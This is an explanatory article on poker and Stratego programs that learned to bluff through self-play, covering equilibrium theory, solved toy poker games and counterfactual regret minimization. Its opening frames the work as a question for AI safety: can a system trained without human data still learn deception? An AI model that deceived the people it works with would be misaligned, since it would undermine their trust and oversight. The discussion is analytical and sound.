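# Superhuman poker and Stratego learned without human data, and what they imply for AI safety

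## What is a hidden-information game, and what counts as learning one without human data?

Several computer programs have learned to play poker and the board game Stratego better than the best human players, using only the rules and games against themselves. They also learned to bluff without human examples. A *bluff* is an action, such as a large bet on a worthless hand, that works because the opponent may mistake the player's hidden position for a different one.

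The poker programs are Libratus, which beat four top professionals at the two-player game in 2017, and Pluribus, which beat professionals at six-player tables in 2019. In Stratego, DeepMind's DeepNash reached expert level in 2022, and in 2025 Ataraxos, from Carnegie Mellon, New York University and MIT, beat the most decorated player in the game's history. In contrast, the strongest programs for Diplomacy, a board game of shifting alliances, relied on records of human play.

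Some proposals for safer AI would train a powerful system only on subjects like mathematics or physics, so that it learns nothing about people and knows little that would help it deceive them. If a program can work out how to bluff from the rules of a card game, how much safer would that restriction make the system?

### Why poker is not like chess

In chess and Go, both players see the whole position. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, describe the right choice in such games as conceptually simple, since a player should pick the move that leads to the most valuable position. Finding that move is still hard. Poker is an *imperfect-information game*, in which a player lacks some information that another player has. The value of a bet in poker depends on what the opponent concludes from it, and a sensible opponent's conclusion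 depends on how the player would have bet with other cards. If a player bets big only with the best possible hand, opponents will fold. Brown and Sandholm (2017), who built the poker program Libratus, conclude more generally that an action's value depends on how often the player takes it.

This breaks the method that chess programs use, which is to look some moves ahead and score the positions at the end. Brown and Sandholm illustrate the failure with rock-paper-scissors in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, the 2019 paper on Pluribus. Suppose one player chooses first and keeps the choice secret until the other has chosen. A chess-style search for the first player looks one move ahead and scores each option on the assumption that the opponent will play rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each. All three options score zero, so always playing rock looks as good as anything else.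 But those scores are correct only if the opponent doesn't adjust, and an opponent who switches to always playing paper will beat rock every time.

### The game theory

An *information set* is the group of all game situations that a player cannot tell apart at a given decision. Suppose a player in a two-player poker game holds a pair of kings and no shared cards are on the table yet. The opponent could hold any of 1,225 two-card hands from the remaining fifty cards. Those 1,225 situations form a single information set, so the player needs one plan for all of them.

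That plan can include chance. A player using a *mixed strategy* chooses among actions at random, with set probabilities. A rock-paper-scissors player might throw each shape a third of the time. The probabilities can also be unequal, as when a poker player raises with a given hand 70 per cent of the time and calls with it otherwise.

A *two-player zero-sum game* is a game for two in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, like a poker game between two friends where every dollar that one wins comes out of the other's pocket. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, write the condition as

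$$V_i(\pi) \geq V_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i})$$

for every player $i$ and every alternative strategy $\pi_i'$. Here $\pi$ is the full set of strategies, $V_i$ is what player $i$ earns on average, and $\pi_{-i}$ is what everyone except $i$ is doing. Two rock-paper-scissors players who both mix in thirds meet the condition, because neither can push an average of zero any higher by switching alone.

Every finite game has at least one Nash equilibrium, though sometimes only in mixed strategies. Brown and Sandholm explain that in a two-player zero-sum game, a player who uses an equilibrium strategy is guaranteed not to lose on average, whatever the opponent does, provided that the rules favour neither side or the players take turns in each seat. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium player never wins on average either. In a game as complicated as poker, opponents make mistakes, so an equilibrium strategy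 ends up winning even though it is designed only to avoid losing. A program can therefore beat champions without studying them or any other humans. This guarantee fails with three or more players, which matters less for six-player poker than for Diplomacy.

Real programs only approximate an equilibrium, and researchers measure how far off they are by *exploitability*, which is how much more an opponent who responds optimally could win against a strategy than against equilibrium play. For example, suppose a player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds, loses a quarter and ties the rest, so the strategy is exploitable for a quarter of a point per round. A strategy with low exploitability can still look strange to experts, and one that beats many weak opponents can still have a weakness that a strong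 opponent will find.

The programs get close to equilibrium through *self-play*, training in which a program improves by playing copies of itself. Pluribus, for example, began by playing poker at random and gradually shifted towards the actions that did better against its earlier versions.

### The rules of the three games

In *no-limit Texas hold'em*, each player receives two private cards. Four rounds of betting follow, with three shared cards turned face up before the second round and one more before each of the last two. On each turn, a player can fold (give up the hand), call (match the largest amount anyone has put in) or raise (put in more). "No-limit" means that a raise can be as large as all the money the player has left. If everyone else folds, the last player takes the pot regardless of their cards, which makes bluffing possible. Otherwise, the pot goes to the player who can make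 the best five-card hand from their two cards and the five shared ones. The two-player version is called *heads-up*.

*Stratego* is a two-player war game on a ten-by-ten board with two impassable lakes in the middle. Each player secretly arranges forty pieces on the nearest four rows, so the opponent can see each piece's position but not its identity. The movable pieces rank from the Marshal (10) down to eight Scouts (2) and one Spy. Each player also has six Bombs and a Flag, which can't move. Players take turns moving one piece one square, except that a Scout can move any distance in a straight line. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, the players reveal both and remove the lower-ranked one, or both if the ranks are equal. Miners (3) can remove Bombs, and the Spy captures the Marshal if the Spy attacks first. A player wins by capturing the opponent's Flag or leaving the opponent with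 no legal move.

Stratego players reveal information about their pieces by moving them. A piece that has moved cannot be a Bomb or the Flag, and one that has moved several squares at once must be a Scout. Opponents have to guess the rest from a player's behaviour, which can be misleading.

*Diplomacy* is a seven-player game on a map of Europe with 34 supply centres. A player wins by controlling 18 of them. Each turn, all players write their orders at the same time. A unit can hold, move to a neighbouring area, support another unit or help an army across the sea. Support decides most fights, and players can support each other's units, so a player without allies rarely gets far. In the full game, players negotiate before writing their orders, but their promises are not binding. *No-press* Diplomacy is the same game without negotiation.

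No-press Diplomacy is an imperfect-information game because each player can see the whole board but doesn't know what orders the other six are writing at that moment. It resembles rock-paper-scissors on a much larger scale. Bakhtin and colleagues note that players usually need mixed strategies to avoid being predictable, and that a player often has more than $10^{20}$ legal combinations of orders to choose from. They also use a two-player variant, France against Austria, which keeps the huge choice of orders but removes the alliances.

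### How much is hidden

A hold'em player's two private cards can be any of 1,326 combinations, the number of ways to draw two cards from 52. For Stratego, the literature has two figures that look very different. Sokota and colleagues give more than $10^{33}$ possible piece configurations, while the DeepNash paper, *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022), gives $10^{66}$ possible deployments.

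The two teams are counting different things. Forty pieces with the standard numbers of each type fit on forty squares in

$$\frac{40!}{8!\,6!\,5!\,4!\,4!\,4!\,3!\,2!} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{33}$$

ways, and that is one player's choice. Both players choose independently, so the number of complete starting boards is the square of this, about $2 \times 10^{66}$. Perolat and colleagues attach the larger number to "each player", but the arithmetic only works for both together. It also makes their comparison with poker lopsided, because they set it beside roughly a thousand pairs of cards, which is the count for a single hold'em player.

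| | One player's hidden start | Both players together |
|---|---|---|
| Heads-up hold'em | 1,326 | about 1.6 million |
| Stratego | about $1.4 \times 10^{33}$ | about $2 \times 10^{66}$ |

The left-hand column is closer to what a player has to reason about, since players know their own pieces. A poker program can list every hand the opponent might hold and assign each a probability. The methods that won at poker depended on such lists, but no computer can make one for Stratego at the start of a game.

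How much information a game hides does not depend on its size. Perolat and colleagues put the game tree of Go at about $10^{360}$ positions and that of no-limit hold'em at $10^{164}$, yet Go hides nothing. Stratego is hard both because it hides information and because its tree is so large, at about $10^{535}$ positions.

### What "without human data" can blur

All four poker and Stratego programs are described, in some form, as having learned without human data. This is true in an important sense, but it rules out only one of at least four ways people can shape a program.

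"Without human data" rules out one input, **records of human play**. A program trained on such records starts by imitating people, so if it later bluffs, it may have copied the bluff. Designers of programs for the video game StarCraft and for Diplomacy used such records because there were too many possible actions to explore from scratch. Libratus, Pluribus, DeepNash and Ataraxos were trained without them. It makes sense to use the term *human data* only for these records and for human language used in training, and to call the other inputs by their own names.

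**Rules and rewards** also come from people, who have to specify which moves are legal and what counts as winning. The reward is usually just the result of the game, which includes no advice on how to play. Designers sometimes add rewards for intermediate progress, which is called reward shaping. Bakhtin and colleagues cite the video game Dota as a case where experts did this carefully. A designer can also adjust the rules. Sokota and colleagues trained Ataraxos under a rule that declared a draw after 100 moves without a battle, although its matches used a limit of 200. The stricter rule produced a stronger program, perhaps because it discouraged slow play, but the change was small and had nothing to do with bluffing.

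**Design choices** can build knowledge of the game into a program. Pluribus considers only a handful of raise sizes at each decision, and Brown and Sandholm (2019) report in *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that they picked these by hand, after looking at which sizes earlier versions of the program tended to use. Besides the board position, Ataraxos's inputs record whether each piece has ever threatened an enemy piece of a known rank, moved away from one or passed up a chance to attack one. The designers chose these clues, which are much the same as those a good human player watches for, but the program had to learn what they mean.

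DeepNash comes closest to having built-in knowledge of how opponents think. After training, Perolat and colleagues added a hand-written rule based on the assumption that a Spy would attack a Marshal whose identity is known. If an opponent's piece has the chance to make that attack and doesn't, DeepNash concludes that the piece is not a Spy. DeepNash also uses the rule to track what the opponent can work out about DeepNash's own pieces, which helps it avoid bluffs that contradict its earlier moves. The rule made no significant difference when DeepNash played a copy without it, and seemed to help only against people. DeepNash learned to bluff through self-play, but this small piece of human knowledge about play against humans refined its bluffing.

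**Human testers** can also influence a program's design. Vincent de Boer, a three-time Stratego world champion, worked with the DeepNash team from June 2021. He played against successive versions and pointed out weaknesses, which the team used to improve the program. One result was a safeguard that looks two steps ahead and removes obvious blunders. Brown and Sandholm thank eleven people for playing against Pluribus as early testing, and Sokota and colleagues thank three for playtesting and other help, but neither group says how much the program changed as a result. A tester's report can direct designers to flaws that humans are good at finding, even though it is not training data and need not contain any moves for the program to copy.

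Libratus is harder to classify. Brown and Sandholm state that its techniques use no human data, but their paper also describes a self-improver that used the professionals' bets during the match to decide where the precomputed strategy needed more detail. The program then computed how to play in those situations with the same game-theoretic methods as before. The professionals therefore had some influence on Libratus's strategy by the end of the match, although it did not learn to bluff from them.

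## Why does the best strategy include bluffing?

In games like poker, the best strategy already includes bluffing, and a game small enough to solve by hand shows why.

### A betting game with two hands

Two players, A and B, compete for a pot of 1. A is equally likely to receive a strong hand, which always beats B's, or a weak hand, which always loses. Both players know those odds, but only A sees the hand. A can bet 1 or check (decline to bet). After a check, the players compare hands and the better one wins the pot. After a bet, B can fold, which gives A the pot, or call by putting in 1, and then the better hand wins all the money. A therefore gains 2 when B calls a strong hand (the pot plus B's 1) and loses the 1 it bet when B calls a weak one.

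A should bet every strong hand, since a bet wins at least as much as a check, but it is less clear what A should do with weak hands. If A never bluffs and B knows it, B folds to every bet. A then wins the pot with strong hands and nothing with weak ones, earning 0.5 on average. If A bets every weak hand too, half of A's bets are bluffs, so B does best to call them all. A then wins 2 half the time and loses 1 half the time, which again averages 0.5.

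A can do better somewhere in between. If a fraction $q$ of A's bets are bluffs, B's call wins 2 with probability $q$ (the pot plus A's bet) and loses 1 otherwise. Folding earns B nothing. B is indifferent between the two when

$$2q - (1-q) = 0, \qquad q = \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

One in three of A's bets should therefore be a bluff. Since strong and weak hands are equally common, A gets this ratio by betting every strong hand and a random half of the weak ones.

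B also has to mix. A bluff wins 1 if B folds and loses 1 if B calls, while checking a weak hand earns nothing. If B calls with probability $c$, A is indifferent about bluffing when

$$(1-c) - c = 0, \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

A would bluff with every weak hand if B called less than half the time, and would stop bluffing if B called more than half the time. When A bluffs with half the weak hands and B calls half the bets, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so the two strategies are a Nash equilibrium.

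A now earns 1.5 on average with a strong hand, because B calls half the time, and 0 with a weak one. The average across both hands is 0.75, up from 0.5 without bluffing. The whole gain comes from strong hands that B now calls. The bluffs only break even, but without them B would have no reason to call. If A secretly stopped bluffing, A would still earn 0.75 on average until B noticed and stopped calling.

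Ferguson and Ferguson's *The Endgame in Poker* analyses a general version of this game and gives an example from five-card stud, a form of poker in which most cards are face up. One player shows a 5, 6, 7 and 8, and has one hidden card. The opponent shows a pair of kings. The first player wins with a hidden 4 or 9, which completes a run of five, and loses with anything else. Both players know which cards would win, but only the first player knows what the hidden card is.

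In their solution, how often A should bluff depends on how often A has a strong hand. *Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker* calculates that a player who has the winning hand only a quarter of the time, and can bet the size of the pot, should bluff with one losing hand in six. This again makes one bet in three a bluff, and B should still call half the time. But if A has a strong hand at least two-thirds of the time, A can bet every hand and B should always fold, because too few of the bets are bluffs to make calling worthwhile.

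### How the size of the bet matters

The same two calculations work for any pot $P$ and bet $b$. B risks $b$ to win $P+b$, and A's bluff risks $b$ to win $P$. Setting each player's gains equal to their losses gives

$$\text{bluffs as a share of bets} = \frac{b}{P+2b}, \qquad \text{share of bets that B calls} = \frac{P}{P+b}.$$

| Bet | Bluffs among A's bets | Bets that B calls |
|---|---|---|
| Half the pot | 25% | 67% |
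| The pot | 33% | 50% |
| Twice the pot | 40% | 33% |

Card Player's *More About Bluffing Part VI* gives the same bluffing percentages. A bigger bet costs B more to call relative to what B can win, so A can bluff more often before calling becomes profitable. The article adds that in theory it is never right to bluff more than half the time.

That is true of a final bet, but a player can bluff more often when another round is coming. Ferguson and Ferguson also solve a two-round version in which each bet is the size of the pot and A has a strong hand at most four times in nine. B should again call half the time in each round. When B calls a first-round bluff, A should bet again two-fifths of the time and otherwise give up. Their formulas imply that five in nine of A's first-round bets are bluffs, compared with one in three in the second round. A can bluff more in the first round because B,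 after calling, may face another bet three times as large.

### Why frequent bluffs are worth less

In the one-round game, a bluff earns 1 against an opponent who always folds, 0 on average against one who calls half the time, and minus 1 against one who always calls. How often A bluffs doesn't directly change these numbers, but it matters because B responds to it. The table shows what A earns if B knows how often A bluffs and responds as well as possible.

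| Weak hands that A bets | B's best reply | A's average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| None | Fold | 0.5 |
| A quarter | Fold | 0.625 |
| Half | Either | 0.75 |
| Three-quarters | Call | 0.625 |
| All | Call | 0.5 |

Up to the halfway point, each extra bluff takes a pot that A would otherwise lose. Past that point, B calls everything and each extra bluff costs A money. Samuel Sokota, who led the work on Ataraxos, makes the same point in Zewe (2026), *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*. He says that the more often a player bluffs, the more the opponent expects it and "the less each bluff is worth", and that it isn't obvious how to reason about this. The two-hand game takes only a little algebra, but a Stratego player has to strike a similar balance across an enormous number of hidden arrangements.

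Repeated bluffs lose value only if the opponent adjusts. Against someone who always folds, A should bluff every time, and the hundredth bluff would be worth as much as the first. An equilibrium strategy is meant for opponents who might adjust.

### Kuhn's three cards and von Neumann's poker

In the two-hand game, only A has a secret. Kuhn, in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950), solved a game in which both players have one. Each player puts 1 in the pot and draws a card from a pack of three, numbered 1, 2 and 3. The first player can bet 1 or pass. After a pass, the second player has the same choice. A player facing a bet can call it or give up the pot. If nobody gives up, the higher card wins.

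The second player has exactly one optimal strategy. After a pass, they should always bet with a 3, never with a 2, and one time in three with a 1. Betting with a 1 is a bluff, because a 1 cannot win a comparison. After a bet, they should always call with a 3, call one time in three with a 2, and always fold a 1.

The first player has a range of optimal strategies. They can bet a 3 as often as they like, but must bet a 1 exactly a third as often. With a 2 they should pass, then call a later bet with a probability equal to their probability of betting a 1 plus one-third. If either player bets at all, one in four of their bets is a bluff, which matches the formula for a bet of 1 into a pot of 2. The first player can avoid bluffing only by never opening with a 3 either, which Kuhn calls underbidding. Even with perfect play, the first player loses an average of 1/18 per hand, and Kuhn suggests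 this is because they have to act first.

Hidden cards don't guarantee that bluffing is worthwhile, because that also depends on the stakes. Kuhn found that neither player should bluff if the bet is twice what each player put in at the start. When a player bluffs with a 1, the opponent has the 3 half the time and will always call with it. Since the bet now equals the pot, the losses from those calls cancel any gains from bluffing, even if the opponent always folds a 2.

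John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, had already studied a poker game in which each hand is a random number between 0 and 1. Ferguson and Ferguson derive his solution with the same indifference method in *On the Borel and von Neumann Poker Models*. Suppose each player puts in 1 and the first player can either check or bet 2, the size of the pot. The first player should bet with hands above 7/9 and below 1/9, and check with hands in between. The opponent should call with hands above 5/9. Bluffs with the low hands make up a third of the first player's bets, as the formula predicts.

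A player gives up less by bluffing with the worst hands than with middling ones. A middling hand often wins if the player checks and compares cards, but one of the worst hands rarely wins unless the opponent folds. Either kind is likely to lose if the opponent calls.

The first player in this game doesn't need to choose at random, because the opponent can't see whether a bet comes from a high hand or a low one. Norman's *Bluffing as a mixed strategy* shows that this equilibrium disappears if the player can choose among many bet sizes. In his modified solution, the player uses a mixed strategy to bluff with low hands. *Limit Continuous Poker* (2026) studies a related game with a minimum and a maximum bet, where a player whose hand is on the border between bluffing and checking earns the same by checking as by bluffing with a bet of any permitted size.

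*Bluffing as a Rational Strategy in a Simple Poker-Like Game Model* (Guazzini and Vilone, 2013) quotes two motives for bluffing from von Neumann and Morgenstern's book on game theory. A player may want to look strong when weak, or to look weak when strong. Both motives appear in the two-hand game. Bluffing with a weak hand wins the pot when B folds, but at equilibrium those wins only cover the losses when B calls. A makes the extra profit on strong hands, which B sometimes calls because A might be bluffing.

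### Bluffing without psychology

The rules of poker, the chances of each hand and the payoffs are enough to make bluffing optimal. The calculations use no facts about how people show nerves, what frightens them or how they usually play, and they are the same whether or not such a bluff counts as deception. Bluffing sounds psychological when it is described as wanting to look strong or weak, and Kuhn noted that people commonly thought this put poker beyond mathematics.

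A doesn't need to predict what B will do. Suppose A bets every strong hand and half the weak ones. If B always folds, A earns 0.5 from strong hands and 0.25 from bluffs. If B always calls, A earns 1 from strong hands and loses 0.25 on bluffs. A averages 0.75 either way, and any mixture of calling and folding gives the same result.

The caller doesn't need psychology either. In *Game Theory for Humans*, a lecture for an MIT poker course, Hawrilenko considers a player facing a bet of 1,080,000 into a pot of 720,000. By the formula, the player should call 40 per cent of the time. Hawrilenko ranks the hands the player could have at that point that would beat a bluff, and has the player call with roughly the best 40 per cent, which in this example means folding a pair of aces. The lecture's first rule is to forget the opponent's hand, because what matters is how the player would act with all the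 other cards they might have held.

Guazzini and Vilone also had two simple learning programs play a poker-like game against each other. Each program drew one of 25 cards, and both decided at the same time whether to call or fold. A win made a program more likely to call with that card again, and a loss made it less likely. After 10,000 hands, both still sometimes called with the lowest card, although neither had any information about people. The program whose settings made it bluff more also won more money, but neither program was working out the best reply to the other. Against an opponent who does, a player can lose money by bluffing too much, so Guazzini and Vilone go too far when they take the result as a sign that bluffing more is the winning approach.

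Knowing how people tend to play can still help a player win more than an equilibrium strategy would. The economists Van Essen and Wooders describe laboratory experiments in which students failed to mix their actions in the equilibrium proportions, and their successive choices were not independent. An opponent who spots such habits can exploit them. Card Player, for example, advises readers to bluff more than its table suggests against someone who folds too often. But a player who departs from equilibrium to exploit someone else's mistakes becomes exploitable too.

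## How does counterfactual regret minimization arrive at a bluff?

Two equations are enough to solve the betting game between A and B, but nobody could solve hold'em that way. *Counterfactual regret minimization* (CFR) is a self-play algorithm with no instructions about bluffing. After each round, it calculates how much better each action would have done and shifts towards those that would have done better.

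### Regret matching

The *regret* for an action is what it would have earned minus what the player actually earned, assuming everyone else's choices stay the same. *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors played for a dollar. Suppose a player throws rock, the opponent throws paper, and the player loses $1. Paper would have tied, so its regret is $1, and scissors would have won $1, so its regret is $2.

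The player could now switch to scissors, but someone who always switches to the action with the highest regret is easy to predict. *Regret matching* instead chooses at random, in proportion to the regrets so far. If $R^T(a)$ is the total regret for action $a$ after $T$ rounds, and $R^{T,+}(a)$ is the same total with negative values replaced by zero, the probability of playing $a$ next is

$$\sigma^{T+1}(a) = \frac{R^{T,+}(a)}{\sum_b R^{T,+}(b)}.$$

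If no total is positive, CFR gives every action the same probability. In the example, the player next throws paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. Suppose the player throws scissors and the opponent throws rock. That round adds 1 to rock's total and 2 to paper's. The totals for rock, paper and scissors are now 1, 3 and 2, so their next probabilities are 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3.

*A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, by the economists Hart and Mas-Colell, introduced regret matching in 2000. The main version compares each alternative with the action the player used last. CFR uses a simpler version, also from the paper, which keeps one regret total per action. Hart and Mas-Colell show that a player who follows the simpler version does at least as well in the long run as the best single action would have done, however the opponents play.

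### From one decision to a whole game

A poker strategy specifies how to act at every information set, so there are soon too many complete strategies to treat each one as a single action. *Leduc hold'em*, a research game with six cards, has only 288 information sets but more than $10^{86}$ deterministic strategies. CFR instead keeps separate regret totals at each information set.

It then needs a way to value an action at a single point in the game. The *counterfactual value* of an information set is what the player earns from there on, weighted by the chance that the deal and the other players bring the game there. Lanctot, Waugh and colleagues, in *Monte Carlo Sampling for Regret Minimization in Extensive Games*, write it as

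$$v_i(\sigma, I) = \sum_{z \in Z_I} \pi_{-i}^{\sigma}(z[I])\; \pi^{\sigma}(z[I], z)\; u_i(z).$$

The sum is over all endings $z$ reached through information set $I$. The first factor is the probability that chance and the other players lead to the situation in $I$ that precedes $z$. The second is the probability of going from that situation to $z$, and $u_i(z)$ is player $i$'s payoff.

The value is called "counterfactual" because the first factor leaves out the player's own choices, as if the player had been trying to reach the decision. In Kuhn's three-card game, suppose the first player currently always bets with a 2, and so never faces a bet after passing with a 2. If the factor included the player's own choices, every regret at that decision would be zero, and the strategy there could never improve.

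The whole algorithm, following the pseudocode in Gibson (2013), in *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, is short:

1. Set every regret total to zero and give all actions at each information set the same probability.
2. At each information set, compute the counterfactual value of each action and of the current mix of actions.
3. Subtract the value of the mix from the value of each action, and add the difference to that action's regret total.
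4. Add the current strategy to a running sum, weighting it by the probability that the player's own choices lead to that information set.
5. Apply regret matching to the new totals to get the next strategy.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 many times, then turn the running sums into probabilities. The result is the *average strategy*.

### The betting game, iteration by iteration

The betting game, with a pot of 1 and a bet of 1, has three information sets: A with a strong hand, A with a weak hand, and B facing a bet. At equilibrium, A bluffs with half the weak hands and B calls half the time. The numbers below come from running CFR on this game with both players updated at once.

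In **iteration 1**, each player chooses each action with equal probability. With a weak hand, a bet is equally likely to win 1 or lose 1, so betting is worth the same as checking and A has no regret. With a strong hand, betting earns 1.5 and checking earns 1. A receives a strong hand half the time, so the counterfactual values are half of these, 0.75 and 0.5, and the current mix is worth their average, 0.625. The regret is +0.125 for betting and −0.125 for checking.

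B faces a strong bet with probability 0.25 and a bluff with probability 0.25. Calling is worth 0.25 × 2 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.25, folding is worth 0, and B's even mix of the two is worth 0.125. B's regret is therefore +0.125 for calling and −0.125 for folding.

In iteration 2, A bets every strong hand, as it will in every later iteration. A also still bets half its weak hands, and each of those bluffs loses because B calls every bet. The regret for checking a weak hand rises to +0.25, and the regret for betting one falls to −0.25. B's regrets don't change, because a third of A's bets happen to be bluffs, and at that rate calling earns the same as folding.

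In iteration 3, A stops bluffing while B keeps calling, so B loses money. B's total for folding rises from −0.125 to +0.375, and the total for calling stays at +0.125.

**Iterations 4 to 6.** B calls a quarter of the time in iteration 4 and never in iterations 5 and 6. A never bluffs in these iterations, but the algorithm still calculates what a bluff would have earned. A's total for betting a weak hand, which had fallen to −0.75, rises to −0.5, then 0, then +0.5.

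In iteration 7, A's totals with a weak hand are 0.5 for betting and 0.25 for checking, so A bluffs two-thirds of the time. From iteration 8, A bluffs with every weak hand. B's total for calling, which had fallen to −1.25, starts to rise, and B calls again from iteration 11.

| Iteration | A bets weak hands | B calls | Average so far: A bets weak hands | Average so far: B calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
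| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| 3 | 0% | 100% | 33% | 83% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 20% | 55% |
| 7 | 67% | 0% | 24% | 39% |
| 10 | 100% | 0% | 47% | 28% |
| 15 | 100% | 100% | 64% | 46% |
| 25 | 0% | 39% | 46% | 63% |
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 58% | 47% |
| 75 | 0% | 0% | 43% | 52% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 53% | 45% |

The current strategies never settle, because each player keeps overreacting to the other and a regret total that has fallen a long way takes many rounds to recover. The averages also overshoot, but by less and less. *Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2019) notes that the current strategies fail to converge in most versions of CFR, which is why programs normally play the average.

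At iteration 100, A bluffs with every weak hand, and an opponent who knew that could hold A to 0.5 per round by always calling. But the best reply to A's average strategy still leaves A with 0.73, close to the equilibrium value of 0.75.

### Why the averages approach equilibrium

It isn't obvious that separate adjustments at each information set should add up to a good strategy for the whole game. In 2007, Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, proved that they do. Let $R_i^T$ be player $i$'s average regret over the whole game, meaning how much more per round the best fixed strategy would have earned. Let $R^{T,+}(I)$ be the largest average regret for any action at information set $I$, or zero if they are all negative. Then

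$$R_i^T \leq \sum_{I} R^{T,+}(I).$$

If regret shrinks at every information set, it must shrink for the game as a whole. Regret matching guarantees the first part, and the result is

$$R_i^T \leq \frac{\Delta_i\, |\mathcal{I}_i|\, \sqrt{|A_i|}}{\sqrt{T}},$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the gap between the player's best and worst payoffs, $|\mathcal{I}_i|$ is the number of their information sets and $|A_i|$ is the largest number of actions at any of them. Halving the bound takes four times as many iterations.

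The last step, from low regret to equilibrium, depends on the game being two-player and zero-sum. Over the 100 iterations above, A earned an average of 0.753 per round. Both players had an average regret of 0.021, so A would have earned 0.774 with the best reply to B's average strategy, and B would have held A to 0.732 with the best reply to A's. The equilibrium value must lie between those two numbers. As both regrets shrink, the two numbers approach the equilibrium value, and an opponent can gain little by exploiting either average strategy.

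For A, the theorem guarantees only that regret after 100 iterations is below 0.85, about forty times the actual figure. CFR often does much better than its guarantee. Zinkevich and colleagues ran it on a version of limit hold'em simplified to 57 million information sets by grouping similar hands. After two billion iterations, which took less than 14 days on four processors, an opponent confined to the simplified game could win only 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand, whereas a player who always folds loses 750 thousandths. An opponent in the full game could still exploit the differences between hands that the program treated as identical.

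### What fails with three or more players

CFR still drives regret towards zero in other games, but low regret no longer guarantees an equilibrium. Gibson gives an example with two players whose interests are not opposed. The table shows the row player's payoffs, and the column player always earns nothing.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 0 |
| Middle | 0 | 2 |
| Bottom | −1 | 1 |

Suppose that over many rounds they play top-left half the time, middle-right a quarter of the time and bottom-right a quarter of the time. The row player averages 1.25. Always playing top would have earned 0.5, always playing middle 1 and always playing bottom 0, so the row player has no regret. But bottom is worse than middle whichever column the other player chooses.

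The row player did well because the two players' choices were correlated, and averaging each player's strategy separately removes that correlation. If both now play their averages independently, the row player earns only 0.5 and could earn 1 by switching to middle. The original pattern of joint play is a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, which means that no player could gain by committing to a single strategy in advance. Low regret guarantees such an equilibrium in any game, but it guarantees that the separate averages form a Nash equilibrium only in two-player zero-sum games.

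Three-player poker has the same problem, but CFR has worked well there. Gibson partly explains why by proving that, under certain conditions, CFR itself stops using actions that are always worse than some alternative, even though low regret alone doesn't rule them out. His program won the three-player limit hold'em events at the 2012 Annual Computer Poker Competition. This is evidence that it played well against the other entrants, but it doesn't guarantee that the program would do well against an opponent who looks for a weakness.

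### Faster versions

Plain CFR goes through the entire game in every iteration, while *Monte Carlo CFR* samples only part of it. It divides each sampled ending's payoff by the probability of sampling that ending, so rare endings count for more and the regrets are correct on average. Lanctot and colleagues describe two ways to sample. *Outcome sampling* follows one complete play of the game. *External sampling* picks the deal and the opponent's actions at random but tries all of the player's own actions. In a one-card poker game with a 500-card deck, a full iteration took 28 seconds, compared with 46 millionths of a second for outcome sampling and 99 millionths for external sampling. Because the samples are noisy, the algorithm needs more iterations, but the total computing time can still be much lower.

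*CFR+* (Tammelin 2014, *Solving Large Imperfect Information Games Using CFR+*) resets any negative regret total to zero after each iteration. In the betting game, B's total for calling was −1.25 when A began to bluff again in iteration 7, so B kept folding until iteration 11. With the total reset to zero, B would have started calling in iteration 8. CFR+ also updates the players in turn and gives later iterations more weight in the average.

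With the reset, the average strategy converged more than ten times as fast as with plain CFR in Tammelin's tests on one-card poker. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) puts the typical error of CFR+ at roughly $1/T$, compared with $1/\sqrt{T}$ for plain CFR. The $1/T$ rate comes from experiments, and the proven bound for CFR+ is no better than the one for plain CFR.

CFR+ can still be slow to recover from a very bad early iteration. *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018) gives an example with three actions, whose payoffs are 0, 1 and −1,000,000. In the first iteration, the player chooses each action with equal probability. The average payoff is about −333,333, so the first two actions each gain about 333,333 in regret, and the best action is ahead by only 1. CFR+ needs 471,407 iterations before it always chooses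 the best action. *Linear CFR* needs only 970, because it weights each iteration by its number and the first iteration soon has little influence.

In the version of *Discounted CFR* that Brown and Sandholm recommend, the algorithm halves negative regret totals at every iteration and multiplies positive ones by a factor that rises toward 1. This version beat CFR+ in every game they tested. But more forgetting isn't always better. When they combined linear weighting with the reset to zero, the result was worse than either method alone. *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) describes these variants along with newer *predictive* ones, which use the last iteration's regrets as an estimate of the next one's and adjust in advance.

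### The solution of limit hold'em

In January 2015, Tammelin and researchers at the University of Alberta announced that they had used CFR+ to solve heads-up limit hold'em, in which bet sizes are fixed and the number of raises is capped. No imperfect-information game that people play competitively had been solved before, apart from ones simple enough to work out by hand. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) describes the program, Cepheus, more fully.

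Even after the team merged hands that differ only in their suits, the game had $1.38 \times 10^{13}$ information sets. Storing the regrets and the strategy uncompressed would have taken 262 terabytes, so the team compressed them to less than 11. The program ran for 1,579 iterations over 68.5 days on a cluster of 200 machines, using about 900 years of processor time.

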